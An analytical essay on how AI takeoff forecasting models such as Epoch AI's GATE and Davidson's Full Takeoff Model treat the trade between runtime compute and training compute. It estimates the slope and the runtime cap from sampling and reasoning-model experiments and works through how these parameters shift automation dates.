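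Some of the variation in slope comes from AI progress instead of movement along a single tradeoff curve, and a fixed *m* can't capture it. In the formula that Villalobos and Atkinson fitted to AlphaCode, the benefit of each extra OOM of samples grows with the logarithm of training compute, so models trained with more compute gain more from extra runtime. The share of RL in a training run has also changed quickly since 2024, which has changed the slope for the run as a whole.

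### A range to use

A slope of 1 to 2, with 1.5 as a central value, is defensible for a model that defines training compute as the compute for the whole run and runtime as FLOP relative to a system with enough training for the task. This range includes Jones's 1.2, the 1.45 for repeated sampling, the 1.5 that Ord uses for pretraining and, at its upper end, the 2 that follows from scaling pretraining and RL together.

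Values on either side of the range deserve some probability. Values down to about 0.7 are supported by measurements from strong play in Hex, the MIRI comparison once it is converted from tokens to FLOP, and RL-heavy training runs. Epoch's falling costs also suggest a low value. No measurement supports values above 2. A calculation gives 2.5, but only if RL has become twice as productive as Ord's charts imply and its gains add to those of pretraining. An analyst could reasonably stress-test a forecast with 0.7 and 2.5.

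GATE's upper value of 4 is harder to justify for a technique's whole span. Slopes that steep occur only near the edge of the span, where more runtime has almost stopped helping. Someone who expects runtime to substitute poorly for training on difficult work should probably keep the slope near 2 and lower the runtime cap.

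## Setting the limit on how far runtime can replace training

The runtime cap is the point beyond which more runtime compute no longer improves a given model's work, whether the model uses it to write more answers, reason for longer or search deeper. *GATE* sets the cap at 5 OOMs by default. Davidson's guesses range from 1 to 6 OOMs, depending on the slope.

Takeoff models treat the cap as a sharp cutoff, but in practice the gains from more runtime compute shrink gradually, and Epoch AI describes diminishing returns outside the usual span. In theory there may be no limit. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) points out that a model which gives every possible text some probability will produce the right answer if it has unlimited attempts. The practical limit depends on the budget for attempts and on whether anyone can tell which attempt is right.

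### The best of a hundred answers

The OpenAI result that Davidson cites comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They compiled GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on it. In the baseline, a model answered each test problem once. In the alternative, the model wrote 100 solutions to each test problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. Cobbe and colleagues trained the verifier on 100 solutions that the first model had written to each training problem, each labelled by whether it ended in the right number.

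With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The thirtyfold figure is roughly the ratio of those sizes. With small training sets the verifier didn't help, probably because it memorised the right answers before it learned to recognise sound reasoning.

Accuracy kept improving up to 400 solutions per problem, which is 2.6 OOMs, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large enough search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They used 100 solutions in most of their tests because that captured most of the gain. The limit therefore depended on the two models used, and a better verifier might have moved it.

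The limit also depended on how long the first model was trained. Over 100 passes through the training data, its accuracy with a single answer rose almost steadily, but the chance that at least one of 100 answers was right peaked within the first few passes and then dropped. The model had become overconfident, so its answers varied less. Takeoff models keep the limit constant however a developer trains, but in this experiment more training reduced what extra runtime could add.

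### Finding the right answer and recognising it

Brown and colleagues measured coverage and precision separately, using up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, and precision is how often a selection method can pick a right answer from the attempts.

Where software can check the answers, coverage is all that matters. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. For many combinations of model and task, coverage *c* after *k* attempts roughly follows:

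*c* ≈ exp(*a* × *k*^*b*)

Both constants are negative, so coverage approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Fitting the curve to the two SWE-bench Lite results gives *a* of about −1.84 and *b* of about −0.21. The curve then predicts 27% coverage for five attempts, reasonably close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues observed. It also predicts that reaching 80% would take about 24,000 attempts, a hundred times as many as reaching 56%. This is an extrapolation from two points, but it illustrates how further gains can require far more runtime compute even when coverage has no ceiling below 100%.

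Where nothing can check the answers automatically, the gains stop much sooner. On MATH, a set of harder maths problems, the coverage of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then selected answers by majority vote, by a general-purpose scoring model, and by a vote weighted with that model's scores. The best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. They place the plateau at several hundred attempts in the abstract and at about 100 in the body of the paper.

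| Experiment | How the answer is chosen | Where extra attempts stop helping |
|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, GSM8K | Verifier trained on the same kind of problem | 400 attempts (2.6 OOMs), then accuracy falls |
| Brown and colleagues, GSM8K and MATH | Voting or a general scoring model | About 100 attempts (2 OOMs) |
| Brown and colleagues, SWE-bench Lite | Software tests | Still rising at 250 attempts (2.4 OOMs) |
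| Brown and colleagues, Gemma-2B on programming contests | Software tests | Still rising at 10,000 attempts (4 OOMs) |
| Brown and colleagues, Pythia models on programming contests | Software tests | Never helps: 0% even at 10,000 attempts |

The last two rows use the same set of contest problems, CodeContests. Google's small Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1%, a more than 300-fold increase, while none of the eight Pythia models solved any. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. Extra runtime compute can multiply a small chance of success, but no realistic amount of it helps a model with almost no chance.

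Most of the shortfall on maths came from failing to select correct answers the model had already generated. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's correct GSM8K solutions and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, so a better verifier would have had sound solutions to select. The plateau at 2 OOMs therefore reflects the selection methods of 2024 and could rise as models get better at judging answers.

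### Curves for reasoning models

Later reasoning models spend most of their extra runtime on longer reasoning. In the charts Ord uses, o1's score on the AIME maths competition was still climbing steadily after a hundredfold increase in runtime compute. But a single test can't be used to measure a limit far beyond that. At 30 points per OOM, a score goes from 0% to 100% in about 3.3 OOMs, so the curve has to flatten by then even if more runtime would still help the model solve harder problems. The chart gives a lower bound of 2 OOMs on the cap, half of the 4 that GATE allows for an ordinary model.

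The limit is real when performance stops improving with more runtime while unsolved tasks remain, as happened with GPT-4o on METR's coding tasks. GPT-5 could do much longer tasks, which suggests that training can raise the limit a lot, though a difference in task length doesn't translate directly into OOMs of runtime. The looped models in *Parcae* also suggest that training affects the limit, since the amount of runtime they could use depended on their training.

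A developer can combine longer reasoning with more attempts. Reasoning 100 times as long in each of 100 attempts uses 4 OOMs more runtime compute, but the gains probably overlap. A model that reasons at length already tries several approaches and drops the bad ones, which is part of the benefit of separate attempts.

### What the cap is a multiple of

The cap is a multiple of a baseline runtime, so it depends on which baseline the modeller uses. Suppose a model that answers immediately can benefit from up to 10,000 times its ordinary runtime. A reasoning version of it already writes 100 times as many tokens per problem, so it can benefit from only another factor of 100. At a slope of 2, that factor of 100 replaces one OOM of training, whereas the full 10,000 would replace two. A modeller who starts from the reasoning version but keeps the cap of 10,000 would let AI do tasks that need ten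 times more training than runtime can make up for.

Subtracting the runtime compute a model already uses from the limit gives only a first estimate, because training a model to reason may extend the range over which more runtime compute helps, as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests. It is safer to measure a new curve, starting from the new model's normal runtime setting.

GATE's default starting point and its cap are at least consistent, because both are based on evidence from before reasoning models. GATE takes its figure for the largest training run at the start of 2025 from Epoch's estimate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, and its cap from Villalobos and Atkinson. A user who moves the start to 2026 and enters a reasoning model's training run has to revise the cap as well.

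Counting attempts overstates the cap, as it does the slope, because a smaller model uses less compute per answer. In the experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, 400 answers from the small model used about 13 times as much compute as one answer from the model thirty times its size. Checking the answers roughly doubles this to 27 times, because the verifier was normally as large as the model that wrote them. The 2.6 OOMs of attempts are therefore about 1.4 OOMs of runtime compute, or slightly less if 400 answers match the performance of a model larger than 175 billion parameters.

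Runtime compute can also grow more slowly than the number of attempts. When Brown and colleagues estimate compute, they count the question once, however many answers the model writes, because the answers can share the work of reading it. If a question has 1,000 tokens and each answer has 100, one attempt takes 1,100 tokens and 100 attempts take 11,000, so a hundredfold increase in attempts takes a tenfold increase in runtime compute.

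### Counting one gain twice

Software progress can already include part of the gain from extra runtime. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (2024) defines software progress broadly, including prompting strategies, tooling, scaffolding and "all other sources of AI progress other than compute". Scaffolding is the software around a model that, for example, lets it use tools or try again. Some of these techniques work partly by making the model use more tokens, so an analyst who measures their full benefit as software progress has already counted some of the trade of runtime for training.

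For example, suppose that a new model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP reaches a score that would have taken 10²⁹ FLOP three years earlier. An analyst concludes that algorithms have become 100 times as efficient. But the new model also uses 100 times as much runtime compute per problem, which at a slope of 2 accounts for a factor of 10, so the real software gain is only the remaining factor of 10. If runtime is capped at 10,000 times the old level, the training-equivalent gain at the cap is 2 OOMs.

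| | Counting the runtime gain twice | Counting it once |
|---|---|---|
| Effective training compute | 10²⁹ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Highest training requirement within reach | 10³¹ FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Runtime for a task that requires 10³⁰ FLOP, as a multiple of the old amount | 100 | 10,000 |

The analyst could also keep the figure of 10²⁹ and treat the new runtime as ordinary. Runtime can then increase by only a factor of 100 before it reaches the cap. That increase replaces one OOM of training, so the highest requirement within reach is again 10³⁰ FLOP.

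The mistake overstates AI capability by one OOM, or 1.4 to 2.5 years of progress at the rates Davidson expects training runs to grow without help from AI. It also understates the runtime compute needed for a task at 10³⁰ FLOP by a factor of 100, so the forecast has 100 times too many digital workers on that task.

If the analyst projects this trend forward, the overstatement grows by an OOM every three years, because software appears to improve by 2 OOMs in that time when it really improves by one. The half of the trend that comes from runtime also can't continue for long, because a second hundredfold increase in runtime would reach the cap.

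GATE's default rate of software progress is less prone to this error than a newer estimate would be. It starts at 70% a year, or about 0.3 OOMs, in line with the 2020 to 2024 benchmark studies that Epoch cites. Davidson assumes a slower rate, with algorithmic efficiency doubling every 2.5 years. Anyone who updates either figure with scores from reasoning models should compare models at equal runtime per task, or turn off the trade-off between runtime and training compute.

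### One cap for every task

GATE and the Full Takeoff Model apply a single cap to the whole economy, but experiments by Brown and colleagues show how much tasks can differ. They compared the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3 at equal runtime compute. The smaller model had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and maths problems written for a proof-checking program, while the larger model nearly always had higher coverage on programming contests.

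How reliably answers can be checked also varies. Proof checkers are reliable, but software tests are less so. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same fix. In 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems they examined, solutions listed as correct failed the problem's own tests. A developer with a new bug may have no test that separates a real fix from a failed one, and someone choosing a business strategy has even less to check the choice against.

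Work that must happen in sequence is another problem. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never notices its own mistakes. One attempt at the whole task succeeds about 0.6% of the time. With 100 attempts and a perfect check at the end, the chance of at least one success is about 45%. If something can check every step and the model retries each failed step once, a single attempt succeeds about 78% of the time, for about 5% more work plus the checking.

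Without checks along the way, the number of attempts needed for long tasks quickly exceeds any cap. In this example, 10 attempts are enough to expect one success on a task of about 45 steps, and each further OOM of attempts adds another 45, so 100,000 attempts are enough for only about 225 steps. If better training raised the model's reliability to 99% per step, 10 attempts would be enough for a task of about that length. Real models catch some of their own errors, so these numbers are too pessimistic, but runtime spent on repeated attempts should still count for less as tasks get longer.

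Longer reasoning can also delay the answer. Separate attempts can run in parallel, but a single line of reasoning has to run in sequence. If a model that normally answers in a minute reasons for 100,000 times as long at the same speed, the answer arrives after 69 days. GATE cannot represent this delay. It counts the compute that a digital worker uses in a year, and Epoch lists the difference between serial and parallel computation among the details GATE leaves out.

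These differences probably don't average out. The cap matters only for tasks beyond the reach of the largest training run, which are likely to include much of the work that is long and hard to check. A cap based on evidence from maths and programming may therefore be too high for those tasks. Research on algorithms could be an exception, since researchers can often test an idea by running an experiment.

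The modellers' main defence is simplicity. Epoch acknowledges in *GATE* that tasks may differ in many ways and that a more realistic account of automation would complicate the model. It uses a simple function to convert capability into the share of tasks AI can do, to keep the model tractable, but notes that the framework could accept any other function.

A modeller could use that freedom to approximate different caps for different tasks. Suppose that the economy-wide cap is 10⁵, the slope is 2, and one group of tasks has a true cap of 10³. Those tasks have a training-equivalent gain of 1.5 OOMs instead of 2.5, so raising their training requirement by one OOM makes them feasible at the right time. However, GATE then sets their runtime compute at 100,000 times the minimum when they first become feasible, although the true figure is 1,000 times. The adjustment corrects the date at which AI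 can do the work but leaves the runtime compute 100 times too high, so people would keep doing the work for longer in the model than they should.

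## Working out the effect by hand

A reader can estimate how extra runtime changes a forecast without running either simulator. The gain formula gives how much smaller the training run can be, and dividing that reduction by the growth rate of training runs converts it to years. A separate check shows whether the world would have enough compute to use the gain. Except for figures credited to a source, the results below are hand calculations from the models' published equations and default values.

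### The gain in GATE

With a slope of 2 and a cap of 10⁵, the training-equivalent gain in *GATE* is 5 / 2 = 2.5 OOMs. Full automation requires a capability of 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, so a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP is enough to make every task feasible. That run is about 300 times smaller than the full requirement, but 200 million times larger than the run *GATE* starts from.

The published ranges allow very different answers. This table gives the gain, in OOMs, at the ends and defaults of both ranges:

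| Slope, *m* | Cap of 10³ | Cap of 10⁵ | Cap of 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Full automation needs a training run of 5.6 × 10³⁵ FLOP at the bottom left and 3.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the top right, nearly 2 million times less.

The top right corner conflicts with what AI could do in 2025. A gain of 7 OOMs gives GATE's starting run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a capability of 5 × 10³², and the automation schedule then puts 42% of tasks within AI's reach at the start of 2025. Most of this would have gone unnoticed because compute was scarce. All of GATE's starting runtime compute would support only about 150 digital workers on the hardest of those tasks. Even so, it is hard to believe AI could have done 42% of the world's tasks in 2025 for anyone willing to pay enough.

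The same check works for any settings. The starting run is 10.8 OOMs below the full-automation requirement, and the gap accounts for 55% of that distance. The remaining 4.9 OOMs is the largest gain that keeps AI at 10% of tasks at the start. A slope of 1 with the default cap gives a gain slightly above this limit.

The limit is tighter if full automation is easier. With a requirement of 10³³ FLOP and a gap fraction of 0.8, both at the ends of their recommended ranges, the limit is 1.5 OOMs, and the default gain implies that AI could automate about 26% of tasks in 2025. Davidson applies a similar filter to his random draws, resampling the other parameters until they no longer imply that AI can already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development.

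### How many more tasks come within reach

Between the threshold and full automation, each OOM of capability adds about 15% of tasks, so a gain of 2.5 OOMs adds about 38 percentage points. Only training runs between 3.6 × 10³⁰ and 10³⁴ FLOP get the full 38 points. Below that range, part of the gain goes to reaching the threshold, and above it, AI reaches full automation before using the whole gain.

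| Largest run (effective FLOP) | Tasks AI can do without extra runtime | Tasks AI can do at the cap | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 10²⁹ | 10% | 24% | 14 |
| 10³⁰ | 10% | 39% | 29 |
| 10³¹ | 17% | 55% | 38 |
| 10³² | 32% | 70% | 38 |
| 10³³ | 47% | 85% | 38 |
| 10³⁴ | 62% | 100% | 38 |
| 10³⁵ | 77% | 100% | 23 |

AI from a 10³⁰ FLOP training run can do two fifths of the work in the economy if it uses extra runtime compute, but barely changes the economy otherwise.

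### Why the gain moves dates more than it changes takeoff length

Extra runtime compute lowers both ends of the automation schedule by the same number of OOMs, so they stay 5.9 OOMs apart. Without it, automation rises above 10% at a training run of 3.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP and finishes at 10³⁶·⁵. With it, automation rises above 10% at 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP and finishes at 10³⁴.

Let *g* be the gain, Δ the gap and *r* the growth of the largest run, with all three in OOMs and growth per year. If *r* is constant:

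- both the start and the end of automation come *g* / *r* years earlier
- the time between them is Δ / *r*, which doesn't depend on *g*

So a modeller who changes the slope or the cap is, to a first approximation, changing the date of takeoff and not its length.

Three growth rates cover most of the plausible range. The lower two are Davidson's rates without help from AI, 0.7 OOMs a year early in the process and 0.4 late in it. The third is 1 OOM of effective compute a year, which combines growth in physical compute with better algorithms. Epoch AI reports that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. That is 0.7 OOMs of physical compute a year, and GATE assumes that algorithms add 0.3 OOMs a year at the start.

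| Gain (OOMs) | Years saved at 0.4 OOMs a year | At 0.7 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 17.5 | 10 | 7 |

With GATE's other defaults, these rates give the following times, in years after the start of 2025:

| Growth (OOMs a year) | Automation starts, without and with extra runtime | Automation finishes, without and with extra runtime | Years between start and finish |
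|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12.2 and 5.9 | 27.0 and 20.8 | 14.9 |
| 0.7 | 6.9 and 3.4 | 15.4 and 11.9 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 4.9 and 2.4 | 10.8 and 8.3 | 5.9 |

The differences between columns are more useful than the dates. Epoch AI doesn't present GATE's output as a forecast, and it considers the model's numbers much less reliable than its general patterns. A calculation that assumes constant growth deserves even less trust.

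### When the length does change

If growth varies over time, a small gain makes takeoff start earlier by *g* divided by the growth rate at the start, and end earlier by *g* divided by the growth rate at the end. Takeoff therefore becomes shorter if growth slows during it and longer if growth speeds up.

Suppose the largest run grows by 1 OOM a year until the start of 2031, and by 0.4 OOMs a year after that because spending can't rise as fast. Without extra runtime compute, automation in GATE starts late in 2029 and finishes in 2043, about 13 years later. With it, automation starts in 2027 and finishes in 2036, a little over 9 years later. Extra runtime compute therefore brings the start forward by 2.5 years and the end by 6.25.

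A slowdown of this kind is likely, since part of today's growth comes from a source that runs out. GATE's starting stock of runtime compute, 10²⁸ FLOP a year, is 200 times its largest run. Even if the planner moved all of it into training, the run would grow by only 2.3 OOMs. At least 6 of the 8.3 OOMs between the starting run and 10³⁴ therefore have to come from more chips, better chips and better algorithms, and GATE's default ceiling limits algorithms to 4 OOMs.

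Davidson points out that if training requirements are low, developers may still be using only a small fraction of the world's chips for their largest run when takeoff begins, so they can cross the gap quickly by raising that fraction. An earlier takeoff has the same advantage. In his model the fraction triples each year, so an extra OOM of room lasts about two years, during which runs grow by 0.7 OOMs a year instead of 0.4. By a hand calculation, this shortens a takeoff of 4 OOMs from about 8.4 years to 6.9.

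Research is also easier at an earlier date. In GATE, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency falls as efficiency rises, because good ideas become harder to find and because efficiency approaches its ceiling. For the same research spending, efficiency grows about three times as fast at 10 times its 2025 level as at 100 times that level. Spending would probably be lower earlier, but this matters much less, since a tenfold cut in spending slows progress by only 28%.

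AI's help with research speeds up growth. If growth depends on the share of tasks that AI has automated, the faster growth also comes earlier, and takeoff keeps its length. If growth instead sped up on fixed dates, the start of takeoff would move more than the end, because growth is faster near the end.

The rate for converting OOMs into years is the one that applies before AI speeds up research. Suppose runs grow by 0.4 OOMs a year before takeoff, then cross Davidson's 4-OOM gap in five years (his best-guess simulation result), an average of 0.8 OOMs a year. A gain of 2 OOMs brings the start of takeoff forward by 2 / 0.4 = 5 years, and the end by the same amount if growth depends only on automation. Dividing by the 0.8 average instead would give 2.5 years, half the right answer.

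The equal shift also assumes that the modeller knows what the training requirements would be without extra runtime. Epoch's reasoning for GATE's gap fraction suggests that this isn't quite the case. Epoch cites predictions of substantial automation over the next decade, notes that current trends add about 5 OOMs of compute in a decade, and so places the threshold near 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. This calculation leaves out extra runtime. At the same 0.5 OOMs a year, a model with GATE's default gain reaches the threshold in less than five years.

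This may not be a mistake. After ten years of that growth, AI could do about 12% of tasks without extra runtime and 50% with it, and the second figure fits "substantial" better. But if Epoch meant that automation would start after a decade, the threshold should be 2.5 OOMs higher, at 10³³ FLOP. The gap would then be 3.5 OOMs instead of 5.9, and its fraction 0.32, below the recommended range. Anyone who sets the start of automation from observed AI systems, which already use some extra runtime, has the same problem. For them, a larger gain brings forward only the end of takeoff, so it shortens takeoff.

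### Checking that the runtime exists

At the cap, the hardest task in GATE needs 10⁵ times its minimum of 10²⁴ FLOP a year. One digital worker therefore uses 10²⁹ effective FLOP a year, ten times all the runtime compute in the model at the start of 2025. Larger stocks of compute would support these numbers of digital workers, if they all did that task:

| Runtime compute (effective FLOP a year) | Largest run of 10³⁴ (at the cap) | Largest run of 10³⁵ | Largest run of 10³⁶·⁵ (minimum runtime) |
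|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 10³² | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 10³⁴ | 100,000 | 10 million | 10 billion |
| 10³⁶ | 10 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

The hardest task is an extreme case, because the others need less runtime. With a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP, each 1% step down in difficulty cuts the runtime per worker by about 40%, until the tasks need no extra runtime. The average over all tasks is about a fiftieth of what the hardest task needs, or 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year per worker. GATE's labour force is 3.6 billion people, spread evenly across tasks. Matching all of them with digital workers would take about 7 × 10³⁶ FLOP a year, 700 times the compute used in the training run.

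If the world has less runtime than that, the largest run has to be bigger before AI can match the whole labour force. Because the slope is 2, making the run ten times larger divides the runtime needed by 100. The ratio of runtime needed to run size therefore falls by 3 OOMs, so the usable gain at full automation is 2.5 OOMs minus a third of the shortfall in that ratio, measured in OOMs. The same method gives the usable gain at the point where AI can match everyone doing the easiest 20% of tasks, where a ratio of about 8 is enough.

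| Runtime compute a year, relative to the largest run | Usable gain at 20% of tasks (OOMs) | Usable gain at 100% (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 200 times | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 700 times | 2.5 | 2.5 |

GATE starts with a ratio of 200, which would make most of the gain usable. The ratio falls if training runs keep growing faster than the world's compute, which happens when developers give training a rising share of that compute. If the two amounts are equal, full automation requires a training run of about 9 × 10³⁴ FLOP instead of 10³⁴.

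Scarce runtime therefore shifts the start of takeoff only a little, because the early tasks are easy and take little compute to run, and shifts the end more. Under the *Takeoff speeds report*'s definition of automation, which requires enough copies, extra runtime lengthens takeoff. The gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks grows by 0.2 OOMs at a ratio of 200 and by 0.6 OOMs at a ratio of 1, which is between three and eleven months at growth of 0.7 OOMs a year. This effect is small and opposite in direction to that of slowing growth.

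Comparing costs leads to a similar conclusion. At the cap, a year of work on the hardest task uses 10²⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of a 10³⁴ FLOP training run. If the run cost $1 trillion, a digital worker would cost $10 million a year. World output per worker in GATE is about $31,000, and the digital worker would cost that much only if the run cost about $3 billion.

In 2025, $3 billion would have covered a year's depreciation on $10 billion of chips, which deliver about 10²⁸ FLOP a year at GATE's starting price. For $3 billion to buy 10³⁴ FLOP, effective compute has to become a million times cheaper. This is within GATE's ceilings, which are 4 orders of magnitude for algorithms and 5 for hardware. But a developer could reach 10³⁴ FLOP much sooner by spending more, and the hardest tasks would then become feasible well before they were worth automating. A price of $31,000 is too strict a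 limit, though, because when AI does everything else, the few remaining tasks hold back the whole economy, and people would pay far more than today's wages to have them done.

### The same calculation for the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson gives the gain directly, as 1 to 3 OOMs, so the slope and the cap drop out of the first step. With his requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and gap of 4 OOMs, the results are:

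| Gain (OOMs) | Run at which AI can do 20% of tasks | Run at which AI can do all tasks | Years saved at 0.4 OOMs a year | Years saved at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10³² | 10³⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10³¹ | 10³⁵ | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 10³⁰ | 10³⁴ | 5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 10²⁹ | 10³³ | 7.5 | 4.3 |

A training run of 10³³ FLOP covers about 38% of tasks without extra runtime compute. If extra runtime compute adds the equivalent of 1 order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute, the run covers about 56% of tasks. It covers about 78% with 2 OOMs and all of them with 3.

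Including the trade brought Davidson's best-guess date forward by about five years. In the table, that corresponds to a gain of 2 OOMs at the slower growth rate and 3.5 at the faster one, so his simulation probably used a gain in the upper half of his range. This doesn't determine the slope, because many pairs of slope and cap give the same gain.

With extra runtime compute, GATE's training run is 10³⁴ FLOP. This equals 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ FLOP in the units of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which count from 2020 algorithms. GATE therefore requires about as much training compute as Davidson's model does with a gain of 1 OOM or less. Davidson's model also gives 10³⁴ FLOP when the gain is 2 OOM, but the two figures match only because their units differ.

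### Starting from a newer training run

GATE's starting run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is out of date. As of September 2026, the model with the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 4, launched in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This figure is physical compute, not effective compute, but at GATE's rate algorithms had improved by only about 0.15 OOMs since the start of 2025, so the difference hardly matters.

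Entering the new figure in GATE also raises the threshold at which automation starts. The gap is a fraction of the distance between the starting run and full automation, so a larger starting run makes the gap smaller. At the default fraction of 0.55, the gap shrinks from 5.9 to 5.4 OOMs and the threshold rises from 3.6 × 10³⁰ to 1.3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Automation would then start later in the model because AI developers had made more progress than originally assumed. Raising the fraction to about 0.61 keeps the threshold where it was.

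The cap needs revising as well, because Grok 4 is a reasoning model. If it already uses 100 times the runtime compute of an older model in ordinary work, and its total limit is unchanged, the cap left for further increases is 10³ and the gain is 1.5 OOMs. Full automation then requires a run of 10³⁵ FLOP, 8.3 OOMs above Grok 4. GATE's old starting run was the same distance from 10³⁴, because the tenfold larger run offsets the lost OOM of gain. Updating the run but not the cap would put full automation 1 OOM too close, or 1 to 2.5 years too early at the growth rates above.

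Training runs have probably grown since Grok 4, but developers rarely publish the figures. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, or roughly 10²⁸ after adjusting for algorithmic progress since the start of 2025 at GATE's rate. With the default cap, automation in GATE starts to rise above 10% at almost exactly this level. With the cap of 10³, it starts to do so about 1 OOM higher.

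## Testing how much the results depend on these parameters

Hand calculations treat the growth of training runs as given. In a simulation, the trade affects that growth, because chips and algorithms improve sooner if extra runtime compute lets AI take over research tasks sooner. Measuring the full effect therefore requires running the simulation with and without the trade. Davidson reports one such comparison for the Full Takeoff Model, in which including the trade made his best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier.

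### How large a five-year effect is

Few other changes to the model matter as much. When Davidson compares his dates with those of the biological anchors framework, he attributes about six years of the difference to early AI systems, which speed up research and raise output. He attributes about two more years to faster growth in spending on training runs.

The same comparison puts full automation in 2044 for a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, six years before the biological anchors date. The 2044 date probably leaves out the effect of trading runtime compute for training compute. The two causes of the earlier date already account for eight years, so other factors must delay it by about two. If the trade brought it forward by five more years, those factors would have to delay it by seven. If the trade is left out, reading 2044 as the best guess with the trade included would place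 full automation about five years too late.

Davidson's other results provide a rough check on the five-year figure. In the same comparison, lowering the training requirement from 10³⁹ to 10³³ FLOP moves the date from 2050 to 2038, or two years per OOM. He also ran his random draws twice, with median requirements of about 10³⁶ and 10³¹ FLOP, and got median dates of 2043.3 and 2033.7, again about two years per OOM. At this rate, five years correspond to a training-equivalent gain of 2.5 OOMs. The true gain is probably somewhat smaller, because the lower requirements in these comparisons come with narrower effective FLOP gaps, which delay full automation in his model. Extra runtime lowers the requirement without narrowing the gap, so each OOM of gain should bring the date forward by more than two years.

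### Why the cap ranks seventh

Davidson also tested the parameters one at a time. He moved each from its conservative value (slower takeoff) to its aggressive value (faster takeoff) while holding the others fixed. He concluded that these matter most for takeoff speed, in this order:

1. The full-automation training requirement
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel, which sets how much faster progress gets when research effort doubles
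4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy
6. How much the tasks that people still do hold back research
7. The cap on the trade, meaning how far longer thinking can reduce the training requirement

His summary ranks the parameters but doesn't give the number of years behind each place, so seventh could mean a few months or more than a year. The slope is not on the list. The model's website has a separate report on parameter importance. Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, calls that report a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

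Extra runtime moves the start and end of takeoff by roughly the same amount, so the cap should have almost no effect on takeoff length. That makes its seventh place surprisingly high. It probably ranks this high because an earlier takeoff leaves developers more room to raise the fraction of the world's chips used in one training run.

Between the two sets of random draws, cutting the median requirement by 5 OOMs shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years, or about three months per OOM, and part of that came from narrower gaps. This suggests that raising the gain from 1 OOM to 3, the two ends of Davidson's range, would shorten takeoff by less than six months. If each OOM makes the date two years or more earlier, the same increase would make it at least four years earlier. Ranking parameters by their effect on the date could therefore put the cap in quite a different place.

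The slope is missing from Davidson's ranking because his cap applies to the training-equivalent gain itself. His slope therefore affects only the runtime compute per digital worker, which is rarely a bottleneck in his model. In GATE the slope also helps set the gain, so anyone who used Davidson's ranking to decide what to test there would leave out an important parameter.

### Ten thousand random draws

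Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis uses 10,000 random draws of the parameters, which cover combinations that varying one parameter at a time would miss. He samples the cap, like most parameters, from the range between its conservative and aggressive settings. He takes the training requirement from the biological anchors distribution, but raises it by one order of magnitude because full automation is a harder target than the one in that framework. He also lowers the probability that training needs more compute than evolution used, from 10% to 4%.

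| Percentile | Full automation, median requirement 10³⁶ | Takeoff length (years) | Full automation, median requirement 10³¹ | Takeoff length (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 2027 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 2028.6 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 2033.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 2044.1 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 2054.9 | 6.1 |

The lengths cover only runs that reach full automation before 2100.

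These results include the trade but don't isolate its effect. Unless the conservative setting for the cap rules out the trade, all 10,000 runs use it to some extent. Davidson's main correlations don't involve the trade. He made investment in different areas of AI grow quickly or slowly together, paired higher training requirements with wider gaps, and paired lower requirements with faster growth in investment. He thinks he overestimated the correlations, which makes extreme outcomes too common, although the limits on each parameter make them less common.

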